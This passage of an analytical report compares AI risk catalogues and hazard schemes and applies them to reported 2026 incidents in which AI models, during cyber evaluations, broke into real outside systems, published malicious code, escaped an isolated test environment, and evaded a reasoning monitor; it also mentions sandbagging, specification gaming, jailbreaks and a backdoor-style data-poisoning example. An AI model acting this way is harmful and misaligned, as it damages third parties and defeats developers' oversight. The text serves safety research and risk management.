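When raters thought a requirement concerned an AI-specific risk source, they named the source in their own words. This gave 107 labels for 44 requirements: the 27 in the final class and 17 others that at least one rater had put there. Two researchers separately merged labels with the same meaning and dropped any they couldn't trace to the legal text. They then settled their differences by discussion and ended up with 40 sources. The kappas don't cover this step, so they don't show whether another pair of researchers would have produced the same 40.

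The list has three clusters. Seventeen sources concern data, such as inaccurate labels and the leakage of sensitive information. Thirteen concern the interaction between people and AI, such as automation bias and overseers who lack the necessary skills. Ten are technical or concern cybersecurity, such as lack of robustness and model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself.

The clusters group hazards more by the order of the articles than by the nature of the problems. For example, unsuitable hardware is in the cluster on people and AI because it comes from Article 13, which lists the information providers must give deployers. A team using the clusters to assign work would have to move unsuitable hardware to a different one.

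Some sources are also broader than others. The Act moves from a general principle to particular attacks, so "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" covers data poisoning, model poisoning and several other entries, and a provider could count the same problem two or three times.

### The Act's list and AIHM's list

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues left the comparison with AIHM and other lists to later work because they first needed to establish what the Act covers. Matched by meaning, nine AIHM hazards have a clear counterpart among the 40 sources, six have a partial one and nine have none, though another reader might classify a few differently.

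| AIHM hazard | Nearest source in the Act's list | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data labels | Inaccurate data labels | Clear |
| Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Clear |
| Lack of robustness | Lack of robustness; adversarial input | Clear |
| Discriminatory bias in the data | Harmful data bias | Clear |
| Too few data, or data unlike those in operation | Unrepresentative data; inappropriate quantity | Clear |
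| Untrustworthy data source | Inappropriate data source | Clear |
| Harm to users' data privacy | Leakage, misuse and unauthorised access | Clear |
| Wrong degree of transparency to users | Lack of transparency during operation | Clear |
| Missing hardware requirements | Inappropriate hardware | Clear |
| Inadequate description of the operating conditions | Data unsuitable for the intended purpose | Partial |
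| Wrong degree of automation | Inappropriate set-up of human oversight | Partial |
| Inadequate planning of performance requirements | Insufficient accuracy | Partial |
| Insufficient documentation of development | Insufficient traceability | Partial |
| Inappropriate data splitting | Inappropriate data preparation | Partial |
| Lack of explainability | Output that people can't interpret | Partial |

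Some of the close matches in wording may be there because both lists come largely from Siemens and share three authors. But the Act does mention labelling and data poisoning, so the overlap isn't only in the wording.

Documentation is only a partial match, even though the Act has 20 documentation requirements, because the two teams classify it differently. In AIHM, missing documentation is a hazard like any other. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues put documentation requirements in a separate class. These are included in the list of risk sources only if a rater also saw an AI-specific risk in them, so the list omits something the Act plainly requires.

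The nine AIHM hazards without a counterpart are overfitting, data drift, concept drift, a mismatch between test and operational data, unreliability in rare cases, missing confidence estimates, unrealistic synthetic data, poor understanding of the data, and poor choices in model design. Seven of these are among the 11 technical hazards on AIHM's list. This fits the study's observation that the Act requires accuracy and robustness in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards.

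A provider still can't ignore them, because they can cause the problems on the Act's list. Overfitting, for example, is one cause of insufficient accuracy. Developers can learn what to achieve from the Act's list, but the other list also shows them where to look.

Drift is missing partly because the study covers only Articles 9 to 15, while other parts of the Act deal with monitoring after release. Article 9's duty to identify foreseeable risks would also cover drift. One source on the Act's list, bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops, does concern models that change over time. AIHM has no entry for such bias, although it could affect the factories in the section on lifecycle stages, where managers watched one site more closely and so recorded more errors there.

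AIHM, in turn, lacks about half of the 13 sources on people and AI. The missing ones include automation bias, unsuitable interfaces, unskilled overseers, and having no way to intervene or stop the system. On AIHM's axes, automation bias would be a socio-technical application hazard of stages 4 and 5, and an unsuitable interface could be one as early as scoping. Both belong in the row that AIHM leaves empty. In the benefits office described earlier, caseworkers with two minutes per case approve whatever the tool suggests. The Act's list would lead the office to ask whether caseworkers have the skills and means to disagree, though it has no entry for lack of time.

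A missing stop function would be a technical application hazard, because an engineer can test for it by trying to stop the system. But it fits AIHM's definition of a hazard badly. A sorting machine without a stop button may sort perfectly, so it loses no functionality unless its designers made stopping one of its required functions. A missing stop function isn't a typical hazard under Guide 51 either, because it is the absence of a safeguard, like a missing fence around a garden pond, where the pond is the hazard. Several of the Act's 40 sources are also absent safeguards, including the lack of monitoring options and of ways to intervene.

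When a team checks for them matters more than whether it calls them hazards. AIHM introduces additional safeguards mainly at the end of its loop, if a hazard is still above its threshold after treatment. But a stop function has to be in the design before anyone knows which hazards will remain. A team using AIHM under the Act would therefore do well to add it to the list at the scoping stage and test it again before release.

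## Catalogues sorted by cause and by kind of harm

A company that wants to know what could go wrong with AI can also consult the many risk lists published by researchers, governments and other companies. The lists are hard to compare because the same word can mean different things in different lists. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. To make the lists comparable, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies them by cause and by domain, which roughly means the kind of harm.

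### Building the repository

The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, began in April 2024 by searching for English-language documents that classify AI risks in general. They left out lists that cover only one sector, such as medicine, or only one kind of risk. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their choices and showed them the most promising records first. They stopped once they were no longer finding relevant records. The team kept 43 documents but may have missed a few relevant ones, because nobody looked at 9,343 of the 17,288 records.

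The first version contained 777 risks from these 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. Experts have since recommended 122 more documents, and the team has accepted 31 of them. The December 2025 version added nine documents and about 200 risk categories, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

The total of 1,725 includes many repeats. The team copies each category and subcategory as its author wrote it, so the same problem enters the database again whenever another document lists it. Some of the documents are also closely related. Three have Weidinger as lead author, and AIHM draws on Steimers and Schneider's *Sources of risk of AI systems*, which is also in the collection. The percentages below therefore show how often authors write about a risk, which may have little to do with how often it causes harm.

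### Why there are two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues found two kinds of existing frameworks. Some authors classify how, when or why a risk arises, but too broadly to describe what could go wrong. Others list specific hazards and harms without exploring the causes. Because the categories of one kind often didn't fit the other, the team built a taxonomy of each kind and coded the risks in both. According to MIT Sloan, using both lets a user distinguish models deliberately trained on toxic content from models that display it by accident.

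The team built each taxonomy by trying to code risks with an existing one and changing it where risks didn't fit. For causes, they started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*, which combines two periods (before and after deployment) with four causes: people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment, and the AI system itself. After three rounds, their taxonomy of causes consisted of three questions, which they could answer for 1,480 of the risks.

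| Question | Answers and their share of the coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk? | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent: is it an expected outcome of pursuing a goal? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination is risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment (18%), followed by risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment (14%). In the 2024 version, coders attributed 51% of the risks to AI and 34% to humans. The gap has since narrowed, but this may only reflect which documents the team added.

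An early draft had separate answers for "both" and "unclear", but the team merged them into "other" to keep the scheme simple. As a result, a reader who finds a risk marked "other" under intent can't tell whether it can arise both intentionally and unintentionally or whether the source didn't specify.

The entity class also needs care, because the coders followed each author's wording. "The tool discriminates against women" counts as a risk from AI, while "developers chose poor training data" counts as a human one, even if both sentences describe the same project. Coders attributed 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI, although people choose the data and decide how to use the results. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks through training requirements and AI-caused risks through technical standards. For discrimination, that would put most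 of the effort into technical standards because of how authors worded the risks.

The repository's low share of risks before deployment is consistent with AIHM's stage numbers, because the repository records when a risk occurs, and people mostly come to harm once a system is in use. AIHM's stage number shows when a team should first deal with a hazard, and for 21 of the 24 hazards it is 3 or lower, which means before the system is deployed.

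### The seven domains

The team based the domain taxonomy on a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Weidinger and others, which had six areas. They added a seventh because many risks in the database concerned failures of the AI system itself and fitted none of the six. The seven domains now have 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Examples | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
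| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment of a group, hate speech | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False statements, filter bubbles | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda, weapons, fraud | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Job losses, concentration of power, emissions | 19% | 77% |
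| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals, lack of robustness, opacity | 26% | 78% |

The typical document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. The repository is useful because a company that relies on a single published list will probably miss whole kinds of harm. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from interactions between AI systems, and 3% cover the welfare of AI systems.

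The domains mix harms with causes and faults. "Malicious actors and misuse" names a cause, and between 82% and 89% of the risks in each of its subdomains are intentional, so the causal taxonomy gives a user much the same information. Lack of robustness is a fault, and the harm it leads to depends on what the system does. It may kill a cyclist if the system is a self-driving car, or deprive a job applicant of an interview if the system screens CVs.

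The team also left out how likely or severe each risk is. One person coded each risk, discussing it with colleagues where necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code new risks the same way.

### AIHM in the repository

The repository includes AIHM as document 59. This was a close call, since the team's own rules exclude documents about how to assess risks.

The paper reports the codes for each document as a whole. AIHM's entries cover all nine answers to the three causal questions but only six of the 24 subdomains. Five are easy to match to hazards on AIHM's list: unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, security attacks, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. The sixth, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", is puzzling because it covers abilities such as deception and weapons development, and none of AIHM's 24 hazards resembles these.

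AIHM has no entries coded under human-computer interaction, although the wrong degree of automation could have gone there. It also has none under misinformation, misuse, or socioeconomic and environmental harm, partly because it counts only causes of lost functionality as hazards.

### Catalogues for builders and auditors

IBM publishes its AI Risk Atlas, a reference for people who build with AI, in the documentation for watsonx, its platform for developing AI products. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, the Atlas is organised by lifecycle stage, which makes it closer to AIHM than the repository's taxonomies are. It is also much broader than AIHM, as Slattery and colleagues found that it includes risks from all seven domains and 16 of the 24 subdomains.

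Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, wrote its taxonomy for auditing, which means judging a system that somebody else built. Naming a risk is easier than the steps that follow, in which the auditor has to test the system, decide how bad the result is, and defend the grade. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* shows these steps for one risk, the leakage of personal information.

The example uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often it revealed them. With no example to imitate, the model revealed none. After one example of a model disclosing such information, the rate was 51%, and after three it was 84%. Eticas maps these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5, where 5 is the highest. The grade depends on the worst result, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade.

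Reporting only the average of the three rates, 45%, would hide the most useful finding, that the model resists a simple request but complies after a single example. Eticas also lowers the threshold for the top severity from 60% to 30% when a model reveals personal information from its training data, because the user never entered the information and does not know it is exposed.

AIHM also lists harm to data privacy, but each team chooses its own metric and acceptance criterion. Eticas's fixed thresholds make audits of different systems easier to compare, but Eticas publishes them in full only for its worked example. Outsiders can therefore check how it reached the E grade in that example, but not how it would reach most other grades. Eticas describes even the published thresholds as a first attempt.

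Eticas links its entries to 18 other frameworks. Its entry for personal information leakage matches entries in seven of them, including the repository, IBM's Atlas and the EU AI Act. A company that has tested for such leakage can reuse the evidence under these other frameworks, though a regulator may not accept the same test just because the names match.

### Three hazards in three schemes

The table classifies three of AIHM's hazards under AIHM and under the repository's two taxonomies. The repository classifications are based on its class definitions, so its coders may have classified a particular entry differently.

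| Hazard | Scheme | Placement | What a risk manager learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | AIHM | Monitoring and maintenance; technical; system | Software can compare live inputs with the training data, and the developer can retrain the model |
| | Causal taxonomy | Other; unintentional; after deployment | Nobody need have done anything wrong, and tests before release may not reveal it |
| | Domain taxonomy | Lack of capability or robustness | The system may fail at its task |
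| Discriminatory data bias | AIHM | Data collection and preparation; socio-technical; system | People have to choose a measure of fairness and check the data before training |
| | Causal taxonomy | Human; unintentional; before deployment | Someone made a poor choice without meaning harm |
| | Domain taxonomy | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Particular groups may suffer, and discrimination law may apply |
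| Data poisoning | AIHM | Data collection and preparation; technical; system | Software can scan the data, and the developer can remove bad examples and retrain |
| | Causal taxonomy | Human; intentional; before deployment | There is an attacker, who may try again |
| | Domain taxonomy | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The security team should be involved and should look for other attacks |

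Data drift fits the causal taxonomy worst, because the world can change without a person or an AI system deciding anything. Yampolskiy's original taxonomy had a class for the environment that would have suited drift, but the team dropped it when they simplified the answers. In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, "other" covers ambiguous cases and any remaining reason, so drift shares a class with risks that were described vaguely.

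How data bias is classified depends on how it is described. The table follows AIHM, which treats the hazard as a shortcoming in the data. If an author describes the resulting decisions instead, the same problem would probably be classified as a risk that AI causes after deployment, as most of the repository's discrimination risks are. Its domain may change too. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women belongs under unfair discrimination, while a pedestrian detector that misses dark-skinned people fits "unequal performance across groups".

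AIHM and the causal taxonomy each give the manager a useful fact about bias and poisoning that the other does not. In AIHM, the two hazards have the same stage and level but different modes, so the manager learns that bias calls for a discussion of values and poisoning for a scan. In the causal taxonomy, they differ only in intent, so the manager learns that poisoning involves an opponent.

### Starting from the harm or from the cause

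AIHM sorts hazards by what a team should do next, while the catalogues mostly sort risks by what happened or who gets hurt. Which approach is more useful depends on what people already know.

Suppose a bank receives complaints that its lending model rejects good applicants from one district. The bank can choose a domain immediately, because the complaint describes the harm. It can't yet choose a hazard from AIHM's list, since the cause could be wrong labels, too few examples from that district, or drift after a new factory opened there. The domain helps the bank decide whom to inform and which laws to check. The bank's data scientists can then test possible causes from AIHM's list, and the entry for the actual cause suggests how to treat it.

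This is also why domains suit records of incidents. A journalist can often find out who lost money or was injured, but rarely whether a developer split the data badly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that classifies reported incidents by risk domain, cause, type and severity of harm, and the people affected. Shared classes also allow incidents to be compared with laws. Researchers from the initiative and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have classified more than 1,000 governance documents by risk, actor and lifecycle stage, among other things, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). A regulator could compare these documents with the incident records to look for harms that keep occurring but that few laws mention.

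A developer at the start of a project has no complaints to work from yet. AIHM's entries indicate whether to check the labels, the sample or the performance metric, which the domain "unfair discrimination" doesn't.

A manager who uses both kinds of list needs to know which causes lead to which harms. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) try to make these links explicit. First-order risks come from choices in the conception, design and implementation of a system, and concern the ways it can fail. Second-order risks, such as discrimination or environmental damage, are the consequences of the system interacting with the real world. If a system isn't vulnerable to a first-order risk, its developers can drop the second-order risks associated with it. This saves work, but it is safe only if the list of links is complete. For example, a developer who rules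 out discrimination because the data is unbiased may overlook a biased performance metric that could also cause it.

Tan and colleagues also count the application itself as a first-order risk. In one of their examples, slightly inaccurate essay-scoring software does little harm when used on ungraded homework but could deprive a student of a university place if it marks a national exam. AIHM's labels for the software would be the same in both cases, so only the acceptance criterion could reflect the difference.

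### Does intent matter for treatment?

AIHM has no axis for intent, although it separates incorrect labels from data poisoning, which often means separating accidental errors from deliberate ones. Intent matters little for repairing the model, since the developers have to correct or remove the bad examples and retrain either way.

It matters more for assessment. Suppose a team has 100,000 labelled pictures of road signs, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the errors are accidents, they are probably scattered over many kinds of sign and will hardly affect the model. An attacker could instead put all 100 wrong labels on pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker, labelling them as speed limits. The model may then learn to classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit.

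The error rate is 0.1% in both cases, so an inspector who checks 1,000 labels at random has the same chance of finding at least one error, about 63% (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). On average the inspector will find one, which looks like ordinary carelessness. Accuracy on a normal test set won't reveal the attack either, because hardly any of the test signs have stickers. A limit on the share of wrong labels is therefore a reasonable criterion for accidents but a poor one for attacks. To detect an attack, the team has to look for patterns among the errors and try to trigger the failure on purpose.

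Intent also affects what happens after the repair. Clearer instructions will probably reduce a contractor's mistakes, but an attacker who still has access to the data can poison the next version. The company has to cut off that access, find out which other models used the same source, and perhaps call the police. Deleting the bad examples at once, which is reasonable after an accident, may destroy evidence of an attack.

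Even so, a fourth axis probably isn't the best way to add intent to AIHM. Data poisoning is the only one of the 24 hazards that always involves an attacker. Most of the others, such as overfitting and drift, are normally accidental, and a few can be accidental or deliberate. Lack of robustness, for instance, leaves a model open to both sensor noise and manipulated images. A team could more simply ask of each hazard whether someone could cause or exploit it on purpose and would have a reason to, as the power-grid and railway teams did for attacks on their detectors.

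An intent axis wouldn't cover misuse either, because a voice-cloning tool still works as intended when a criminal uses it to impersonate someone's daughter and ask for money. Omitting misuse is a serious problem for anyone who sells such a tool, since intentional human acts after deployment are the largest group in the repository.

The repository's own intent class is useful only together with the entity, because it covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including a goal pursued by an AI system. Coders classed 51% of the risks of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones as intentional acts by AI. A manager would respond to such a system by retraining it or restricting what it can do, whereas responding to fraud involves catching the fraudster.

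Whether a risk is coded as intentional also depends on how authors describe it. Slattery and colleagues found security attacks, large-scale disinformation and fraud in IBM's Atlas, yet none of the Atlas's risks is coded as intentional. Presumably the Atlas describes what can happen without mentioning intent. Developers who find a batch of wrong labels have a similar difficulty, because they may not be able to tell from the labels alone whether someone planted them. They can save a copy before correcting anything, look up who supplied the batch, and accept no more data from that source until they know whether the labels were planted.

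## General-purpose models and agents

AIHM's list grew out of a neural network that only found faults in a power grid. A single general-purpose language model may translate contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and other companies can build it into products that its developer has never seen. Developers also turn such models into agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser.

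### Where the scheme strains

Schnitzer and colleagues define a hazard as a cause of lost intended functionality, but a general-purpose model has no single intended functionality. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that a model's false statement can count as either a failure to tell the truth or an ability to write fiction. A hospital might accept invented statements in at most 1% of summaries, while a novelist wants the same model to invent nearly everything. The developer therefore can't set one acceptance criterion for both uses.

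Many developers of the most advanced models set thresholds for capabilities instead. According to Ziosi and colleagues, specific safeguards are triggered when a model reaches a given level of ability. These thresholds measure what a model can do, but not how likely or how severe the harm is. US aviation rules limit risk more directly, by allowing failures that prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours.

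Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model. If a company allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the last, eight releases in a row can all pass while the risk more than doubles (1.1<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.14).

Another problem is that several companies may work on the same model. A developer trains a model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to make it more useful and safer. A second company may fine-tune it again for its own product, which a third may then use. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless and widely used. In AIHM's terms, this hazard arises at the second company's modelling stage, which comes after the first company's deployment. Readers can't tell from the stage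 number alone which company should repeat the safety tests.

Ziosi and colleagues add that companies have no standard way to list the components they depend on or to divide responsibility where components meet. Fine-tuning also makes it harder to distinguish using a model from producing one.

Like the spam filter in the section on lifecycle stages, a general-purpose model can keep learning after release. Its behavior can also change without training, when a user puts new examples in the prompt or connects a new tool. If people paste questions from a public test into a chatbot, and the developer trains the next version on those conversations, the new model may score well on the test because it has seen the questions. Under AIHM, this would be inappropriate data splitting, a stage 2 hazard, but here users cause it after release.

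Adding a retirement stage to AIHM would not always help either. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

The hardest case for AIHM's definition is a capability that is dangerous when the model works as designed. A model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins can help chemists find drugs, but it can also help someone identify toxins. A team building a narrow system can discuss such uses at the scoping stage, but the developers of a general-purpose model may not yet know what it will be able to do. Some abilities appear only in larger models and nobody can predict them from smaller ones, so developers have to find them by testing.

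### A catalogue that isn't a taxonomy

Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue for people who draft standards and codes of practice, and put the entries in the public domain so that drafters can copy them. Each entry describes either a risk source or a measure for managing risk. The catalogue does not advise when to use a measure, but it marks measures that are still experimental.

The catalogue has seven sections, three of which follow the lifecycle.

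| Section | Follows the lifecycle | Example of a risk source | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | Yes | Fine-tuning that weakens safety training | Keeping records of how people collected and labelled the data |
| Model evaluations | Yes | Test questions in the training data | Letting testers attack the final version before release |
| Attacks and failure modes | No | Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training | None |
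| Agency | No | Specification gaming, in which a system completes its task in a way nobody wanted | Testing whether a system can copy itself to other computers |
| Deployment | Yes | Published weights that nobody can recall | Releasing the model to a few users first |
| Cybersecurity | No | Unintended outbound communication | Restricting a system to the permissions it needs |
| Impacts | No | Similar trading models that all react in the same way | Backup systems that don't use AI |

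Gipiškis and colleagues arranged the list only to help readers search it. They say that the arrangement isn't a taxonomy and that some entries belong in several sections. They see no obviously best way to organise such a list and consider completeness more important. That is reasonable for people drafting a standard, who can reorganise the entries as they like. But a company that has to divide the entries among its staff also needs them organised so that people know which ones are theirs.

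The catalogue's section on evaluations adds the most to AIHM, because it lists evaluations themselves as sources of risk, whereas AIHM uses them mainly to find hazards. A developer may choose an auditor who depends on it for business, or use a benchmark (a standard test) that has become too easy to distinguish between new models. Under "agency", the catalogue also lists strategic underperformance, in which a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. This would undermine AIHM's assessment step, because the team would compare a score that is too low with its threshold.

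Some measures are also risk sources. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, but continuing this for too long can make the model less robust on new data. A robustness certificate proves that changes to an input, up to a stated size, can't change the model's output, but an attacker who knows that size can make slightly larger changes. Teams using AIHM are supposed to look for such trade-offs, and these entries give them specific ones to check.

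Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy in an appendix. It classifies harms separately from risk sources. Risk sources are sorted by intent, by whether a human or an AI triggers the risk, and by whether the risk emerges before or after deployment. A further dimension separates isolated failures from system failures, in which each part works as intended but their interaction does damage. The paper's example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, to which several trading algorithms contributed. The last dimension is whether a risk comes from what an AI system can do or from what it does badly.

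### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar distinction. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk to society at large that can spread through the supply chain. The AI Act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the Act, as the code's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

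Under the code, providers must always assess four risks, according to CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and examine three kinds of source:

- **Capabilities** are what a model can do. The law firm BCLP gives the examples of offensive cyber capabilities and the ability to evade human oversight.
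- **Propensities** are what a model tends to do. Examples include discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, lawlessness and a tendency to state falsehoods.
- **Affordances** are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools and networks it can reach.

An agent that writes software may be able to write code that breaks into computers (a capability), and it may tend to keep going when it meets an obstacle (a propensity). Neither does much damage on a computer with no network connection. If someone connects the computer to the internet, the agent's affordances change but the model stays the same.

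AIHM covers these sources unevenly. Several of its hazards, such as discriminatory data bias, cause bad propensities. Its application level includes the surroundings, so some affordances would fit there, but AIHM has no place for dangerous capabilities.

Affordances are difficult to address under the code because the chapter covers models, not the AI systems that contain them, and a customer may decide which tools a model can use. The model's provider can restrict access or set conditions but may not learn about every connection a customer makes.

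Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or automating AI research, and on propensities, such as underperforming on tests. The frameworks cover affordances and the context of use less systematically, which can hide how a model's configuration affects the real risk.

This leads to the first of two open problems they describe in identifying risk sources, which is how to account for affordances, configurations and the interaction between people and AI. They class it as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning that people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. The second problem is how to find complex interactions and unknown risks, which existing techniques capture poorly. They class it as a challenge to established risk management.

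A list like AIHM's could help with the first problem, because an entry such as "the model can reach systems it doesn't need" would prompt a team to check. It can't do much about the second, because it can't include risks that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues also pass on a warning that taxonomies can make a team think it has covered everything. The next section covers methods that start from the system instead of a list.

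Affordances matter during testing too. A company may give a model fewer tools or attempts in a test than users will give it later, so the test understates what the model can do. But in 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its tests had given models more access than the testers knew.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. A model has to break into a computer on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that three models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during such exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,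 the company that had built the test environments.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the application was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

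The misconfigured network and the models' conduct are separate hazards, and AIHM's axes place them differently.

The misconfiguration belongs to the evaluation and deployment stage because it happened when people set up the tests. Its mode is procedural because it came from a misunderstanding between two companies. A simple technical check could still have found it, such as a script on each test machine that tried to contact an outside address before the exercise began. Its level is the application because the fault was in the network around the model, not in the software under test.

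The nearest hazard on AIHM's list is an inadequate description of the operating conditions, which is also a procedural application hazard and whose stages include stage 4. This entry would have been useful because the prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack. Anthropic thinks that stating this clearly would probably have kept the models off the internet.

The models' conduct is harder to classify. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to make a model behave as its developers intend). The models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of a simulation, so their actions looked like an honest mistake.

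Anthropic revised this view in September after rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. When the researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that the false belief was not the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

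Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to pursue a task even when this could do harm.

These faults probably arise during modelling, because Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. But the company searched its training data and found no single root cause. This is a problem for AIHM, which classifies underlying causes. "Recklessness" describes a model's behaviour, which could have any of several causes in training. With a large model, a team may have to classify and treat a behaviour before it can explain it.

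The mode is mainly technical, since researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves and retrain it. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These measurements are uncertain because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated. The acceptance criterion is partly socio-technical, since people still have to decide how carefully a model should check a target that a tester has told it to attack.

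The level is the AI system, so the developer is mainly responsible.

| | Misconfigured network | Models' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Stage where it arises | Evaluation and deployment | Probably modelling |
| Stage where it did harm | Evaluation and deployment | Evaluation and deployment |
| Mode | Procedural | Mainly technical |
| Level | AI application | AI system |
| Who has to act | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic |
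| Nearest AIHM hazard | Inadequate description of the operating conditions | Unreliability in rare or ambiguous cases |
| Nearest risk source in Gipiškis and colleagues | Unintended outbound communication | Specification gaming |
| Kind of source in the EU code | Affordance | Propensity |

Calling the conduct a hazard also requires a broad reading of AIHM's definition. The models' task was to find the flag, and Anthropic found no sign that they attacked anyone for another purpose. They lost intended functionality only if that functionality included leaving other people's computers alone, a requirement nobody had written into the exercise.

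Other incidents show why the two hazards need separate treatment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no misconfiguration to fix. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

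Suppose a company runs 10,000 exercises in which the model can't reach the flag, and 1 in 1,000 has an open internet connection by mistake. If the model attacks outsiders in 80% of those ten exercises, the company can expect eight attacks. Retraining that lowers the rate to 30% would reduce the expected number to three. Checks that find nine of the ten open connections on their own would reduce it to 0.8, and doing both would reduce it to 0.3. Checking connections prevents more attacks in this example, but it doesn't help when the testers open the connection deliberately.

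### Harm during evaluation

Many schemes place harm after deployment, as the AI Risk Repository does for most of its risks, for example. In Anthropic's incidents, however, the models caused harm during tests before release, and the victims were neither users nor customers. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

AIHM's fourth stage includes evaluation, so the scheme has a place for such harm, but its hazard list does little to alert a team to it. The only technical hazard listed for that stage is a mismatch between test data and operational data. That entry would lead a team to check whether the test resembles real-world conditions closely enough, but this test was already taking place in the real world.

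A test can be more dangerous than normal use because its purpose can call for removing safeguards. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the cyber safeguards in its products. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The tests relied on isolation instead, and the isolation failed. Each run also lasted about 10 to 34 hours with no human turns, so the degree of automation is relevant too. AIHM has an entry for the degree of automation at stage 4, but a team would have to realise that it applies to the test as well as the product.

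The January incident was not found until August, because the first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. It also tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, which shows that a technical check is weak when the hazard has distorted the text it relies on.

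Better testing before release might have revealed the conduct, but Anthropic had never tried an exercise that combined signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since added one.

A team could deal with such hazards by treating every test of a capable agent as a small deployment and running AIHM's loop on it. The team would decide which systems the agent may access, check the connections before starting, watch the run live, and have a way to stop it. Anthropic has since introduced more monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners. Gipiškis and colleagues had listed two relevant measures in 2024, isolated test environments and minimal permissions, but in their section on cybersecurity, so a tester who read only the section on evaluations would have missed them.

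### What would have to change in the three axes

The hazard mode labels can stay as they are for general-purpose models, because technical, procedural and socio-technical methods are still the main options. The labels also led to sensible first suggestions for both hazards in Anthropic's tests.

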